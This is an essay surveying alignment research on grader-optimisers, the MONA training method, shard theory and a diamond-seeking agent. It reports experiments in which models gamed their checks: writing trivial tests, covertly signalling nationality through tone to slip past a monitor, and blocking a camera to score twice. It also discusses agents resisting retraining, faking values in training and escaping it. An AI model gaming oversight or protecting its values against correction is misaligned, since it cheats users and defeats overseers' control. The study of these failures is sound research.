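Turner conceded that this is fairly tame when the agent has few actions to choose from. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps shows its overseer 200 options in total, whereas a search over whole plans covers 10<sup>20</sup> plans. If one option in a million would fool the overseer, the agent has only a 0.02% chance of encountering one. But this protection disappears when each step offers a huge number of possible actions. If an action is a 300-word message, and the agent picks each word from a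 list of only 1,000, it could send 10<sup>900</sup> different messages in a single step.

Even with small steps, training can teach an agent to combine innocent-looking actions into a harmful plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an action if it leads to high rewards later, whether or not anyone understands why it does. Farquhar and colleagues tested a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, which removes this connection. At each step t, the two methods train the agent to maximise different quantities:

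ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected rewards at all later steps

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this action

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. So the agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now.

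The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then bad programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward, but its programs did better on hidden, high-quality tests. This held across ten runs of each method.

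In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored better than any fair method could, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the same finances more negatively for an English woman than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model reached roughly the best score a fair method could, and swapping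 nationalities made no difference to its score.

The third was a grid where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera was meant to end the game after one block, but the agent could push a block in front of the camera and then score twice. Agents trained to look far ahead learned the trick, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well, which also made the trick more likely.

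How much performance MONA gives up depends heavily on the overseer. With perfect approval, a MONA agent provably does as well as any agent could. If the approval reflects how an expert would carry on from each point, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But a MONA agent would probably never have found "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA may also have limited what the model learned in the programming test. The researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, MONA training taught it nothing new, although ordinary training still taught it to cheat.

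Cheating also came back when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, the overseer approved a summary if a fixed copy of the model made the right decision from it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because this steered the copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer. They warn that even consulting a prediction market could be risky, since traders might spot the hidden signal, bet on a high reward, and lead the overseer to approve the cheat without understanding it.

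*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms the basic result on the grid and also tries learned approval in place of approval computed from a known good strategy. The learned versions did not match the original's performance. This matters because real overseers won't already know a good strategy.

MONA doesn't stop an agent from exploiting the overseer in a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that lists the expected answers to the tests. If the agent's aim is approval, Turner's objection therefore still applies within each step. Developers would have to make the steps small enough to judge reliably, and they may not know how small that is for a very capable agent. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered those systems too weak to justify the loss of performance.

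### Losing to a stronger searcher

All of these limits make an agent perform worse when its grader is right. In the table, an unlimited search finds much better ordinary plans than the top-1% quantiliser does. One critic of Turner and Baker's essay argued that people will build systems that search for high-scoring plans because planning works. Unless planning is useless, or everyone agrees to avoid it, somebody has to find out how to get its benefits safely. Dai's worry about competition makes this more pressing, since an agent that limits its search might lose to one that doesn't.

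Turner replied that agents don't have to give up planning, but that argmax is a bad way to do it because it wastes computation both on finding plans that fool the grader and on guarding against them. Another reader added that an agent that considered searching every plan and choosing the one with the highest score would foresee a bad result and use some other method. This is convincing for an agent that wants diamonds, but an agent that wants only a high score has no reason to reject the highest-scoring plan.

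Another reader thought that competition wouldn't favour argmax. Estimates of the distant future are so uncertain that which plan is rated highest depends mostly on noise. Practical planners therefore use something closer to softmax, which gives each option a weight proportional to exp(score/b). Dai doubted that this would change much. If an AI rates staying switched on far above being shut down, softmax will still almost always choose to stay on. If the scores differ by 20b, for example, it would accept shutdown about once in 500 million choices.

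A competitor can win by searching somewhat more widely than its rivals, even though Turner is surely right that nobody can check every plan. In the running example with traps, the best of three random plans is worth about 0.6 on average, and the best of 50,000 is worth about 2.8. Wider searches do worse only beyond that point. Turner would answer that a good planner's three ideas aren't random, so better habits of thought can make up for a narrower search. That may be true, but then a restrained agent's competitiveness depends on how good its ideas are before they are graded.

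Builders also have to notice when extra search does harm. In the programming experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning produced worse programs but a higher measured reward, so a company that compared the two systems by reward would have picked the wrong one.

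## Agents that hold the value themselves

Limiting an agent's search makes it look less hard for a high score, but the agent still wants one. Turner would rather change what the agent wants. A follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), describes an agent that wants diamonds and can make plenty of them without a flawless way of judging its plans.

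The essay relies on shard theory, an account of how people and trained networks come to have values, which Turner worked out with the researcher Quintin Pope. Filan (2023), who interviewed Pope for a podcast, asked whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly pursue one coherent goal or have a mishmash of desires triggered by different situations. Shard theory favours the mishmash. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts, and Turner equates a person's values with their shards. Someone who values doing well at school has shards that, in many situations, make them more likely to choose actions that lead to learning and good marks.

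### A value made of small rules

Turner's main example is a person who values candy. Their brain contains a few thousand small rules, built up over a lifetime by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences. Three of these rules might be:

- on seeing candy, grab it;
- if hunger is above 50, the sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal;
- on hearing the word "candy" with hunger above 20, salivate.

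The person would still value candy if the third rule disappeared, responded to the word "sweets" instead, or started at a hunger of 14. But if flowers replaced candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers when hungry. The value also has little effect if the rules cover few situations, or if those situations never arise.

Errors in a grader matter much more under argmax, because the search picks whichever plan scores highest. A faulty candy rule, by contrast, matters only in the situations that trigger it, and a person who knows about the fault can avoid those situations. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. As long as he knows this and isn't already in the house, his kindness gives him a reason to stay away and try to change.

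The dependence on context can also be a problem for developers. Charles Foster, who commented on a draft, noted that an influence learned in one context may not appear in another where developers want it.

A reader, rpglover64, doubted that small changes to a shard have small effects. Making the candy shard slightly stronger, they suggested, might suddenly make the agent favour killing all humans and taking their candy. Turner agreed that such jumps will happen and called them a key source of danger, but thought many other changes wouldn't cause one. So the candy example shows that some damage to a value is harmless, but it doesn't show how much damage is harmless.

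Another reader pointed out that a grader could consist of a billion patterns and survive the loss of a few just as easily. This seems right, so the candy-lover must be protected because nothing in their head searches for whatever sets off their rules most strongly, rather than because they have many small rules.

Turner calls "maximise my candy value" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a name. A grader turns a plan into a number, whereas a shard takes in a mental context and makes some thoughts and actions more likely, so there may be no number to maximise. Someone could invent one, such as the firing rate of the neurons in the candy shard. But those neurons would probably fire fastest in some bizarre situation with no candy in it, even though the person loves candy.

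Turner admits that the complaint is a little pedantic, because people who talk about maximising their values usually mean doing as well as possible by what they care about, which involves no type error. A candy-lover can compare two plans by how much candy they expect from each, and an agent that can compare plans can search for the one that ranks highest. Whether this causes problems depends on how the agent decides which plans to search.

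### Choosing where to look

In Turner's account, a capable agent plans its own thinking. Spending five more minutes on a problem is a choice with predictable results, and the agent makes it with the same values it uses for any other choice.

Turner's account of value-child's school day gives a small example of this. Before class, the child's friends are talking about the video game Fortnite. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about games during maths and learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He does this without looking for the plan he would rate highest for hard work.

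For an agent that wants diamonds, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce, and it treats ways of thinking as plans too.
2. It could search among plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, some of which would convince it that simulating them makes lots of diamonds.
3. It predicts that this search would end with it being fooled and making few diamonds.
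4. It predicts more diamonds from working on better ways to synthesise them, so it does that instead.

In the earlier example, one plan in a million is a worthless trap that scores 100. An agent that wants diamonds and knows about the traps expects a plan worth about 2.3 if it searches 1,000 plans and almost nothing if it searches ten million, so it prefers the smaller search. A grader-optimiser with the same knowledge prefers the larger search, because it expects a score of 100 from that and only about 5 from the smaller one.

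*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* gives the everyday example of a person who likes spending time with friends. They could search for the plan that would most strongly strike them as "hanging out with my friends", but they don't, because they can predict that this would leave them daydreaming alone.

Vivek Hebbar suggested a way to formalise the idea. Suppose the agent is loyal to an ideal measure, U, which it can only estimate with a fallible evaluator, Eval. The agent uses Eval to assess the plan "search widely and do whatever Eval rates highest". If Eval takes its own errors into account, it predicts that the search will select a plan it overrates, so it gives the plan to search a low rating. The agent would still willingly replace Eval with a better estimate of U. Turner doubts that people have an ideal measure like U behind their shards, but thinks that shards can steer an agent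 away from bad searches in the same way.

This is a good argument, because an agent can reject a way of searching without recognising any particular trap, just as people can decide not to read a swindler's letters even if they couldn't spot the flaw in each one.

But the agent has to know roughly how and where it makes mistakes. If it wrongly believes there are no traps, it expects a search of ten million plans to find one worth 3.7, so it goes ahead with the search. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse has the same weakness. Tian and colleagues' planner had a faulty world model that passed its ordinary accuracy test, so an agent relying on that test would have had no reason to be cautious. Turner accepts that an adversarial input can fool a diamond shard, and claims only that the shard won't favour a plan to fool itself.

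Turner also imagines the alignment researcher Nate Soares objecting that an agent implicitly considers more options as it gets smarter, which brings the optimizer's curse back. Turner answers that an agent that wants diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that deludes it, so it will avoid any self-improvement that it predicts would do so. This again requires the agent to predict its own errors, in this case the ones it would make after changing itself.

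### The published pseudocode

Turner's essay includes a short sketch of a program for an agent like value-child. It is meant to work like this:

1. Start with a plan to do nothing, predict its consequences, and use the diamond shard to evaluate them.
2. Sample five possible changes to the plan from the agent's learned model of the world.
3. For each change, predict the consequences of the changed plan, and accept the change if the shard evaluates them more highly than those of the current plan.
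4. When no more improvements turn up, carry out the plan, which may itself be a plan to search in some other way.

The program as printed doesn't do this. In the third step it creates the changed plan but then predicts the consequences of the old one. If the predictions are consistent, the result always equals the current evaluation, so no change counts as an improvement and the agent is left with the empty plan. Replacing "plan" with "newPlan" in one line fixes this. A smaller error in the loop makes the agent act after each batch of five changes instead of first improving the plan as far as it can. Turner described the code as preliminary and said it left a lot out. The errors don't undermine the idea, but the sketch isn't evidence that the design works.

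The corrected program could still fall for a trap like the earlier one, which needs 15 particular actions and looks a little better with each. If each change sets a random one of twenty steps to a random one of ten options, the agent will complete the trap after about 660 changes on average, or about 130 batches of five. A sampler that rarely suggests strange changes would take much longer. So the protection comes from what the sampler has learned and how the agent chooses its searches, and the code doesn't specify either.

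The diamond shard in the program also returns a number, and the agent accepts whatever raises it. This is in tension with the claim that shards may have no number to maximise, and it led Shah to ask why the program isn't itself a grader-optimiser.

### Training a machine to want diamonds

The design is useful only if developers can produce such an agent. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how they might do so with ordinary methods. Developers begin with a large network that has learned to predict many kinds of data and so already has a concept of diamonds. The network learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward whenever the robot gets near a diamond. The tasks start with walking up to a diamond and progress to winning at simulated chess and solving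 difficult mazes, with a diamond at the end of each.

The robot might learn to like shiny objects instead of diamonds. To prevent this, the developers sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching. They do this early, before the network can detect that it is in training and pretend to care about diamonds to avoid modification. Turner expects "is it a diamond?" to be the simplest available rule that separates the rewarded cases from the others, and thinks a few mistaken rewards would do little harm. The developers also penalise the robot for choosing two certain diamonds and reward it for choosing a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this teaches the robot to prefer larger expected numbers of diamonds.

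Later, the agent can predict how further training will change it. If it still mainly wants diamonds, it predicts that losing this desire would lead to fewer diamonds, so it protects the desire. For example, it can test each update on an isolated copy of itself and restore an earlier version if its values drift.

By this stage the agent also has weaker shards for power, reward, games and human approval, and its shards sometimes conflict. The agent might stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss the chance to acquire 100 distant ones, even though it could have fetched the distant ones first and looked at the nearby ones later. It resolves these conflicts by settling on a single stable utility function that all its influential shards prefer to the previous arrangement. Turner calls this a "values handshake".

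Turner offers the story as a plausible template, though many of its details are probably wrong. Open questions include whether the right concept forms, whether the desire attaches to it, and whether the desire survives big changes in how the agent understands itself. For example, an agent that thinks it is a robot may discover that it is software running on many servers, and it is unclear what being "near" a diamond would then mean.

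The reward in this story comes from a grader. One reader therefore asked for the story to be examined as Turner examines other schemes, by finding errors in the reward and describing the behaviour that would exploit them. The main defence of the story is that the network learns to want diamonds before it is clever enough to learn anything more devious, and later rewards strengthen the desire it already has. The reader was unsure how much this order matters in very large networks, where each update changes very little.

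### Soares's reply

Soares, of MIRI, responded to the story in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). Soares expected rewards for reaching diamonds to produce only an unintelligent robot. Tasks that demand real thinking would also reward other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The goal of getting diamonds would split into separate likings for glitter, stylised cuts and being near diamonds.

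Turner replied that the mazes and chess games do demand thinking. Turner accepted that other shards would form, but asked why a liking for glitter would replace the desire for diamonds instead of existing beside it. Turner also agreed that getting the diamond shard to form properly is difficult and is a main way the story could fail, but regarded this as a research problem that fairly simple measures might solve.

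Soares's more serious objection is that an agent may reject its strongest desire when it reflects on its values. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over. Similarly, a desire for diamonds may not survive reflection, even if it dominates the agent's behaviour in training.

Turner answered that if the diamond shard is strong when the agent settles its values, the agent won't adopt a utility function that it predicts will produce no diamonds. A desire to mock may lose out because it directly conflicts with other strong values, such as kindness. A desire for diamonds mostly competes with the agent's other desires over materials and energy, which the agent can divide among them.

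This reply assumes that the diamond shard is active while the agent reflects, and Turner accepts that it must be. Years of solving mazes may not ensure this. One reader expected reflection to favour the influences most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or the pursuit of power. The agent would then treat its other shards as urges to plan around, the way most people treat a craving for ice cream. Another reader suggested training the agent during reflection too, by rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. Developers would then have to tell sincere conclusions from pretended ones.

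Readers also argued over what human evolution implies. One reader noted that people still have children, although evolution gave them many different desires instead of a single desire to spread their genes. Another replied that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leaves no descendants. The first reader answered that some people choose large families even when they have contraception and other opportunities. This suggests that a trained goal can partly survive a large increase in intelligence and power, although nobody designed human evolution to preserve it.

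Soares added that the original diamond problem was to aim an idealised system at one simple target, and that Turner's method wouldn't teach anyone how to do this. Turner hadn't claimed it would. Turner wanted an agent that makes lots of diamonds among other things, and thought an agent devoted purely to maximising diamonds was a poor research goal.

### Fatal mistakes and dangerous ideas

An agent can avoid looking for its own errors and still make a terrible mistake. In an example from a reader called tailcalled, value-child reads some popular neuroscience and learns that brain surgery can treat various conditions. He now believes that he gets distracted in class partly because he hasn't had surgery to make him more hard-working, so he asks a friend to operate on him and dies.

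Turner agreed that value-child could do this, and that he would be choosing the plan because he overrated it, but replied that value-child hadn't gone looking for a plan he would overrate. The two children's motives still differ, but value-child still dies. For Turner's design to be safer in practice, such mistakes must be much rarer than the ones a grader-optimiser seeks out. How rare they are depends on how many plans the agent considers, how accurate its model of the world is, and whether it knows when to doubt that model, which would have saved value-child from acting on his neuroscience.

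Turner also described how one part of an agent could fool another. A shard for luxury goods might favour buying a golden laptop and draw attention to how the purchase helps the economy, because this wins support from the altruism shard. In people this is called motivated reasoning. Turner expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough to complete the values handshake. Until then, a mind made of shards contains some of the adversarial search that the design was meant to avoid.

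Wei Dai thought that human history counts against Turner's optimism, because people are agents with shards and they frequently fall for scams, join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies. Turner answered that in most of these cases other people are trying to deceive them. Dai replied that many crazy religions and philosophies come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner conceded that this made dangerous thoughts seem more common than they had before, but said that the point about grader-optimisers still held.

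Dai worried more about scale. To be as capable as a human society, an AI might have to do as much thinking as the whole society. Suppose one line of thought in a million leads to a disastrous idea that seems convincing. Someone who follows 100,000 lines of thought in a lifetime has about a 10% chance of coming across such an idea. An AI that does the thinking of a million people would come across about 100,000 of them. To reduce its risk to 10%, it would have to avoid all but about one in a million of these ideas.

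Good judgement about what to think about could help an agent avoid many dangerous ideas, particularly if they cluster in recognisable places. But Dai also asked whether such ideas might be even more common in unfamiliar territory, where the agent would have the least experience of its own mistakes.

### From scattered values to one goal

The first reader to comment on *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* thought it described only young minds. Suppose a pandemic closes value-child's school and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. Few of the rules he learned at school apply there. With only those rules, he would get nothing done until he slowly learned new ones. But he can make working hard an explicit goal, look out for new distractions and plan around them.

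The reader expected a maturing AI to do this with all its values, studying its shards, working out what each was for, and combining the results into one utility function to maximise. The reader thought errors would become dangerous at this point. A kind person with rules against killing and in favour of cheering people up might combine them into a strict utilitarianism and then do something extreme with good intentions. An AI with a shard for keeping humans around might conclude that the shard really served a more abstract purpose that didn't require humans.

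Another participant replied that value-child's existing shards lead him to adopt the explicit goal and stick to it, so they remain in control. Few people who take up a moral theory really give up their ordinary loyalties, because those loyalties make them reluctant to. Someone who values time with their family won't spend years away from them calculating exactly how good each kind of family time is. An AI that needs a successor could also copy itself, which is safer than building a maximiser that may have the wrong goal. The first reader answered that a superintelligence could easily write down its values correctly and would then have no reason to hold back.

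*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) argues that training pushes agents towards becoming wrapper-minds, agents whose whole mind serves one explicit goal. Suppose training rewards an agent according to some rule R in a huge variety of environments, including ones it has never seen. Any fixed set of habits will fail in some of them, so the agent needs a way to produce new habits that serve R. It will also sometimes be short of resources, and spending them on any other goal will lower its reward, so training will tend to remove other goals. According to the essay, real training will move agents in this direction, though not necessarily all the way, and will aim them imperfectly at R.

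A critic replied that good performance in training doesn't reveal an agent's goal, because a clever agent that wanted something else could earn just as much reward for as long as that suited it. The critic also thought that a capable agent might escape further training before its other goals had disappeared. This is a strong reply to the claim that agents will pursue R, but it doesn't rule out that they will pursue some other single goal.

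Turner's story ends with the agent adopting a stable utility function, so the dispute is mainly about what controls the process of combining values and how well it goes. The agent's existing shards lead it to reject any function that it predicts will produce few diamonds, which protects it from errors it can foresee. But once the agent has adopted a function, it has a number to maximise, and calling the maximisation a type error no longer helps. If the function overrates some strange kind of object that the agent never thought to check, a wide search could find it.

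## Whether imperfect values fail in the same way as imperfect graders

Rohin Shah thought strong optimisation makes errors in an agent's values dangerous, whether or not the agent turns those values into a single function. A plan picked at random achieves nothing, so a useful AI has to select its plans very strongly. People want it to select for good outcomes, and almost every proposal Shah thought might help relies on people for information about what is good. In Turner and Baker's parable, the mother provides this information for both of her sons. If the AI ends up selecting for something slightly different from what people meant, strong selection can make the result terrible.

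A grader's scores can differ from what people want, and a grader-optimiser exploits the difference by tricking the grader. Training can also give a value-executing agent different values from the ones its developers intended. Shah agreed that exploitation of the grader is a serious problem, but thought that Turner had compared a grader that goes wrong with values that turn out right.

To make the comparison fairer, Shah added a third boy to the parable. His mother tries to teach him to care about working hard, but he learns to value doing challenging things instead. He enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. He cares about something close to what she had in mind, and the gap widens as he gets more freedom to choose his courses, even though he isn't trying to fool her or looking for flaws in her judgement.

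In Shah's other case, an agent in training tries a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. The reward strengthens an influence in favour of making pictures. If the agent later becomes very capable, it could devote enormous resources to making them.

Turner replied that values can survive a lot of damage, as the candy-lover's can. Turner's other example was a person whose decisions are completely controlled by some influence whenever they see a certain QR code, but not otherwise. Their life would probably turn out much the same. Shah accepted this but worried about faults like a liking for pictures of diamonds, which would be active whenever the agent was planning to make diamonds. Turner had written that shards do the optimising, using the rest of the agent's mind, and Shah thought this was why a wrong shard would be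 dangerous. Shah's argument is stronger, because Turner's examples show that some faults are harmless but not that training mostly produces harmless ones.

Shah also didn't find it reassuring that a realistic agent considers only two or three plans, because the agent has to get those plans from somewhere. They might resemble plans that people have tried before, which would help for a while, but people will eventually want new ones. If they come from some safe set, somebody has to say what the set is and why the agent would stay inside it. If the agent's values shaped them, the values may be wrong. And if nothing selected them strongly, the agent probably isn't very capable.

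### Two successes or one

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's side at length, thought Shah was conflating two questions: how developers want an agent to think, and how they can get it to think that way. Turner's essay was about the first. The boy who loves hard courses is an example of failing to get an agent to think as intended, which can happen with any design. Developers who try to build a grader-optimiser might also get an agent that wants something other than high grades.

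Foster then listed what has to go right in each design. To get diamonds from a grader-optimiser, developers need two things:

- an actor whose decisions depend on how the grader would rate its plans;
- a grader whose ratings depend on how many diamonds a plan would produce, and which the actor can't exploit with anything it can think of.

To get diamonds from a value-executing agent, designers need only make its decisions depend on how many diamonds it expects to produce. They don't have to supply a correct procedure for judging plans. The agent works out how to examine plans, avoid silly mistakes and stop others from fooling it, because mistakes would leave it with fewer diamonds. A grader-optimiser also improves its methods, but it does so to get high grades.

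Foster expected readers to object that this assumes the agent has a correct concept of a diamond. But a grader-optimiser also needs correct concepts of the grader and of a high grade. Foster saw no reason why "diamond" should be harder to learn than "the grader". Even if a concept such as "helping" is harder to learn, Foster thought the extra difficulty was tiny compared with that of making a grader impossible to exploit.

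Neither agent needs to be immune to deception. A swindler might trick the value-executing agent into making cubic zirconia, which looks like diamond. Someone might use a faked video to convince the grader-optimiser that its grader had given it top marks. Foster counted both as failures of ability, which the agents themselves would want to fix.

Shah and Foster also meant different things by a design "going according to plan". Shah meant that a grader-optimiser would have a perfect grader, with nothing to manipulate. Foster meant only that developers had built an agent that wants high grades from the grader they chose, and such an agent would still want to manipulate its grader. Foster hadn't assumed a perfect grader because the other design doesn't assume perfect judgement either.

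Foster is right that one design has an extra requirement. Another reader argued that if instilling the right aim has difficulty *a* and securing the grader has difficulty *b*, then doing both has difficulty *a* + *b*, which is more than *a*. Shah replied that *b* might be close to zero for anyone who had already instilled the right aim.

### One problem behind both

Shah thought that instilling values and securing a grader are both hard because people struggle to judge a model's plans accurately. He argued that developers who misjudge plans during training will probably reward thoughts that come from the wrong values, so they need to judge plans accurately to instil the right ones. But if they can judge plans accurately, they already have a secure grader, so anyone who can build Turner's agent could also make a grader-optimiser safe.

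Shah called this argument very loose and noted that it might fail if developers need only an 80% solution to instill values but a solution of 99% or better to secure a grader.

This is a big gap in the argument. Turner stressed that rewards need to be right only in situations that come up in training, and only until the agent is clever enough to protect its own values. A grader has to be right about every plan the actor might propose. If an overseer badly overrates one plan in a million, an agent that tries a million random plans in training will come across about one such mistake, whereas a grader-optimiser can search for all of them. But plans in training aren't a random sample. Each reward makes similar behaviour more common, so one mistake can lead to many more of the same kind, as happened when the model in the loan experiment learned to hint at an applicant's nationality.

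Shah offered two ways to settle the matter. Someone could propose a method that instills the right values without also providing a secure grader, or describe a failure that affects grader-optimisers and has no equally likely counterpart among value-executing agents. Shah gave an example of such a counterpart. Bob, a grader-optimiser, alters his own brain so that he feels as if he has lots of diamonds. A second Bob was rewarded whenever he could see diamonds, came to value the sight of them, and alters his brain to see them everywhere. The second story is possible, but Shah didn't show that it is as likely as the first.

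Foster agreed that the two problems have a common root, but thought it was our inability to read a model's reasons for its decisions. Developers who could read those reasons could choose which thoughts to reinforce in training, even if the resulting plans were too complicated to judge. They could also check whether a grader-optimiser favoured a plan because it had found a flaw in the grader. Foster had little hope of judging plans directly, because a plan can branch in many directions and leave decisions to other agents. If a sufficiently capable AI is working against you, its plan will probably succeed even if you can't see how.

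Shah accepted this as judging plans accurately. A judgement has to be correct, but it doesn't have to rest on a forecast of everything the plan will do. If developers could see that an AI had made its plan to help them in the normal way, they might trust the plan without knowing its details.

By this point Foster accepted that value-executing agents were more promising on balance but not obviously so, and Shah said the two of them had basically converged. Foster still disliked having to restrain a grader-optimiser. Even if developers could read its thoughts, they would have an agent that wants high grades and a separate safeguard to stop it from cheating. They would have to keep the safeguard working, and the agent wouldn't care if it failed. Foster asked why anyone with such good tools wouldn't use them to give the agent the right aim.

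### What counts as a grader-optimiser

Turner wanted researchers to give up several schemes because they would produce grader-optimisers. In the comments on *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Shah asked for a definition of "grader-optimiser" that would support this advice. It would have to cover the systems that approval-directed agents, amplification, debate and similar schemes could plausibly produce, but exclude Turner's own pseudocode. It would also have to imply a high chance of disaster, for reasons that don't apply equally to value-executing agents.

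The pseudocode posed a difficulty because it repeatedly changes a plan and keeps any change that raises the diamond shard's output. Turner answered that a grader-optimiser has a "diamond shard-shard" rather than a diamond shard. This is an influence that favours plans for getting a high output from the part that evaluates diamonds.

Shah applied this to the program. Turner's version predicts how many diamonds a plan will lead to, while the altered version predicts what the diamond grader will output. Both use the same loop to choose plans by their predictions, so neither searches harder than the other. In Shah's view, the altered version is more dangerous only if its grader is much worse at detecting tricks. A grader that could reason about each plan, and gave low scores to any that would lead to it being fooled or replaced, might work well.

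Shah suggested two definitions of a grader-optimiser. The first is a system whose grader would approve of a search for ways to trick it. This definition excludes the pseudocode but doesn't settle whether approval-directed agents are included. Turner rejected it because the shard-shard is tricking a different part of the system, not itself. The second is a system whose planner thinks about the grader, but Turner expects value-executing agents to think about their own evaluations too, to protect them.

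Turner compared the pseudocode to gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, which repeatedly makes small changes that lower a measure of error called the loss. Gradient descent uses the loss at every step without searching for the network with the lowest possible loss. An agent can likewise use a grader at every step without searching for the highest possible grade. Shah replied that minimising loss was a decent first approximation of what training does. Turner then cited results in which small models reached a lower loss by imitating a larger one, which would be impossible if ordinary training had already minimised their loss. Shah didn't really disagree, but couldn't see how such details changed the conclusion.

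Turner then tried some definitions of a grader-optimiser. It bases its decisions mainly on the output of some evaluating part and tries to make that output as high as possible. It plans around the output the grader would give, whereas other agents just use the grader to raise or lower a plan's standing. Turner didn't think any of these attempts was sufficient, and admitted to being somewhat confused about exactly how to distinguish grader-optimisers from other agents.

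Turner's most useful answer was that agents with different values think of different plans, as well as rating plans differently. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman, for example, think of different plans because they have spent years learning about different things. An agent trained to get high outputs from a diamond grader would know many tricks for raising those outputs, and might well think of studying the grader's code. Turner would be surprised if an agent that wanted diamonds came up with a plan to attack its own evaluator. The maze experiment supports the general idea, since actions found by search fooled the predictor far more than recorded ones did.

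Shah didn't dispute this but thought it made everything depend on the agent's training, which Turner's argument had set aside. In practice the two training histories could be almost identical. Developers can reward an agent only for what some grader classifies as diamonds, so the histories differ only where the grader makes mistakes.

Turner also guessed how hard each of them thought the various tasks were:

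| Task | Turner's view | Turner's guess at Shah's view |
|---|---|---|
| Get an agent to aim at high grades | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Get an agent to hold a chosen value | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Get good results from that agent | Hard | Hard |

Turner hoped they had resolved much of the disagreement. Shah didn't think so, because he still had no coherent concept of a grader-optimiser that included approval-directed agents but excluded the pseudocode.

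### Having appealing thoughts and wanting them

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how AI modelled on the human brain might behave, suggested a clearer distinction. In Byrnes's account, each thought that occurs to a person feels more or less like a good idea, and the person acts on the ones that feel best. That feeling is the brain's grader. People do what they feel motivated to do, almost by definition, so everybody optimises a grader in this sense. Unlike most people, a certain kind of hedonist goes further and asks, "How can I have thoughts that feel as good as possible?"

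Byrnes also described an agent as having a mental map of the world, with its goal somewhere on the map. The goal might be in the region that represents diamonds, or in a small region that represents the agent's own evaluating part giving a high score. The same basic algorithm chooses the agent's thoughts in both cases. Byrnes thought Turner's essay sounded as if it was about this algorithm in some places and about the hedonist, the agent whose goal is the high score, in others.

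Turner found nothing to disagree with. Turner had always been arguing against agents whose goal is a high score, and had never meant to rule out an algorithm that picks highly valued thoughts. After further discussion, Turner blamed the apparent disagreement on unclear writing and added the December 2022 clarification. Byrnes warned that powerful learning systems might, though not inevitably, develop from the ordinary kind of agent into the hedonistic kind, and expected Turner to agree.

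The distinction partly provides the definition that Shah wanted. It excludes the pseudocode, because its prediction is about diamonds, and includes an approval-directed agent whose goal is approval. But it doesn't cover most of what amplification and debate would produce, since Shah and Turner both expected those methods to lead to direct goals. It also doesn't show that disaster is likely, which still depends on how good the grader is.

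Byrnes had another objection, which is closer to Shah's. A programmer and a value-executing agent each want diamonds as they themselves understand them, while a grader-optimiser pursues diamonds as the grader understands them. If either agent's target differs from what the programmer meant, the programmer will think that agent has found a loophole. The value-executing agent will think it has found a brilliant way to make diamonds, but it seems free of internal conflict only because the programmer's understanding has been left out of the comparison.

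A little notation helps here. Let V(p) be the worth of plan p to the programmer, W(p) its worth by the agent's own standard, and S(p) the agent's estimate of W(p). Then

S(p) = V(p) + [W(p) − V(p)] + [S(p) − W(p)].

The last bracket is the agent's error in predicting how well the plan will turn out by the agent's own standard. A value-executing agent wants to keep this error small, and Turner's argument that it will avoid searches that would fool it applies here. The middle bracket is the difference between the agent's values and the programmer's. The agent has no reason to reduce this difference, because a picture of a diamond isn't a mistake to an agent that values pictures. So a value-executing agent guards against one of the two errors, whereas a grader-optimiser has no reason to reduce either kind of error in its grader.

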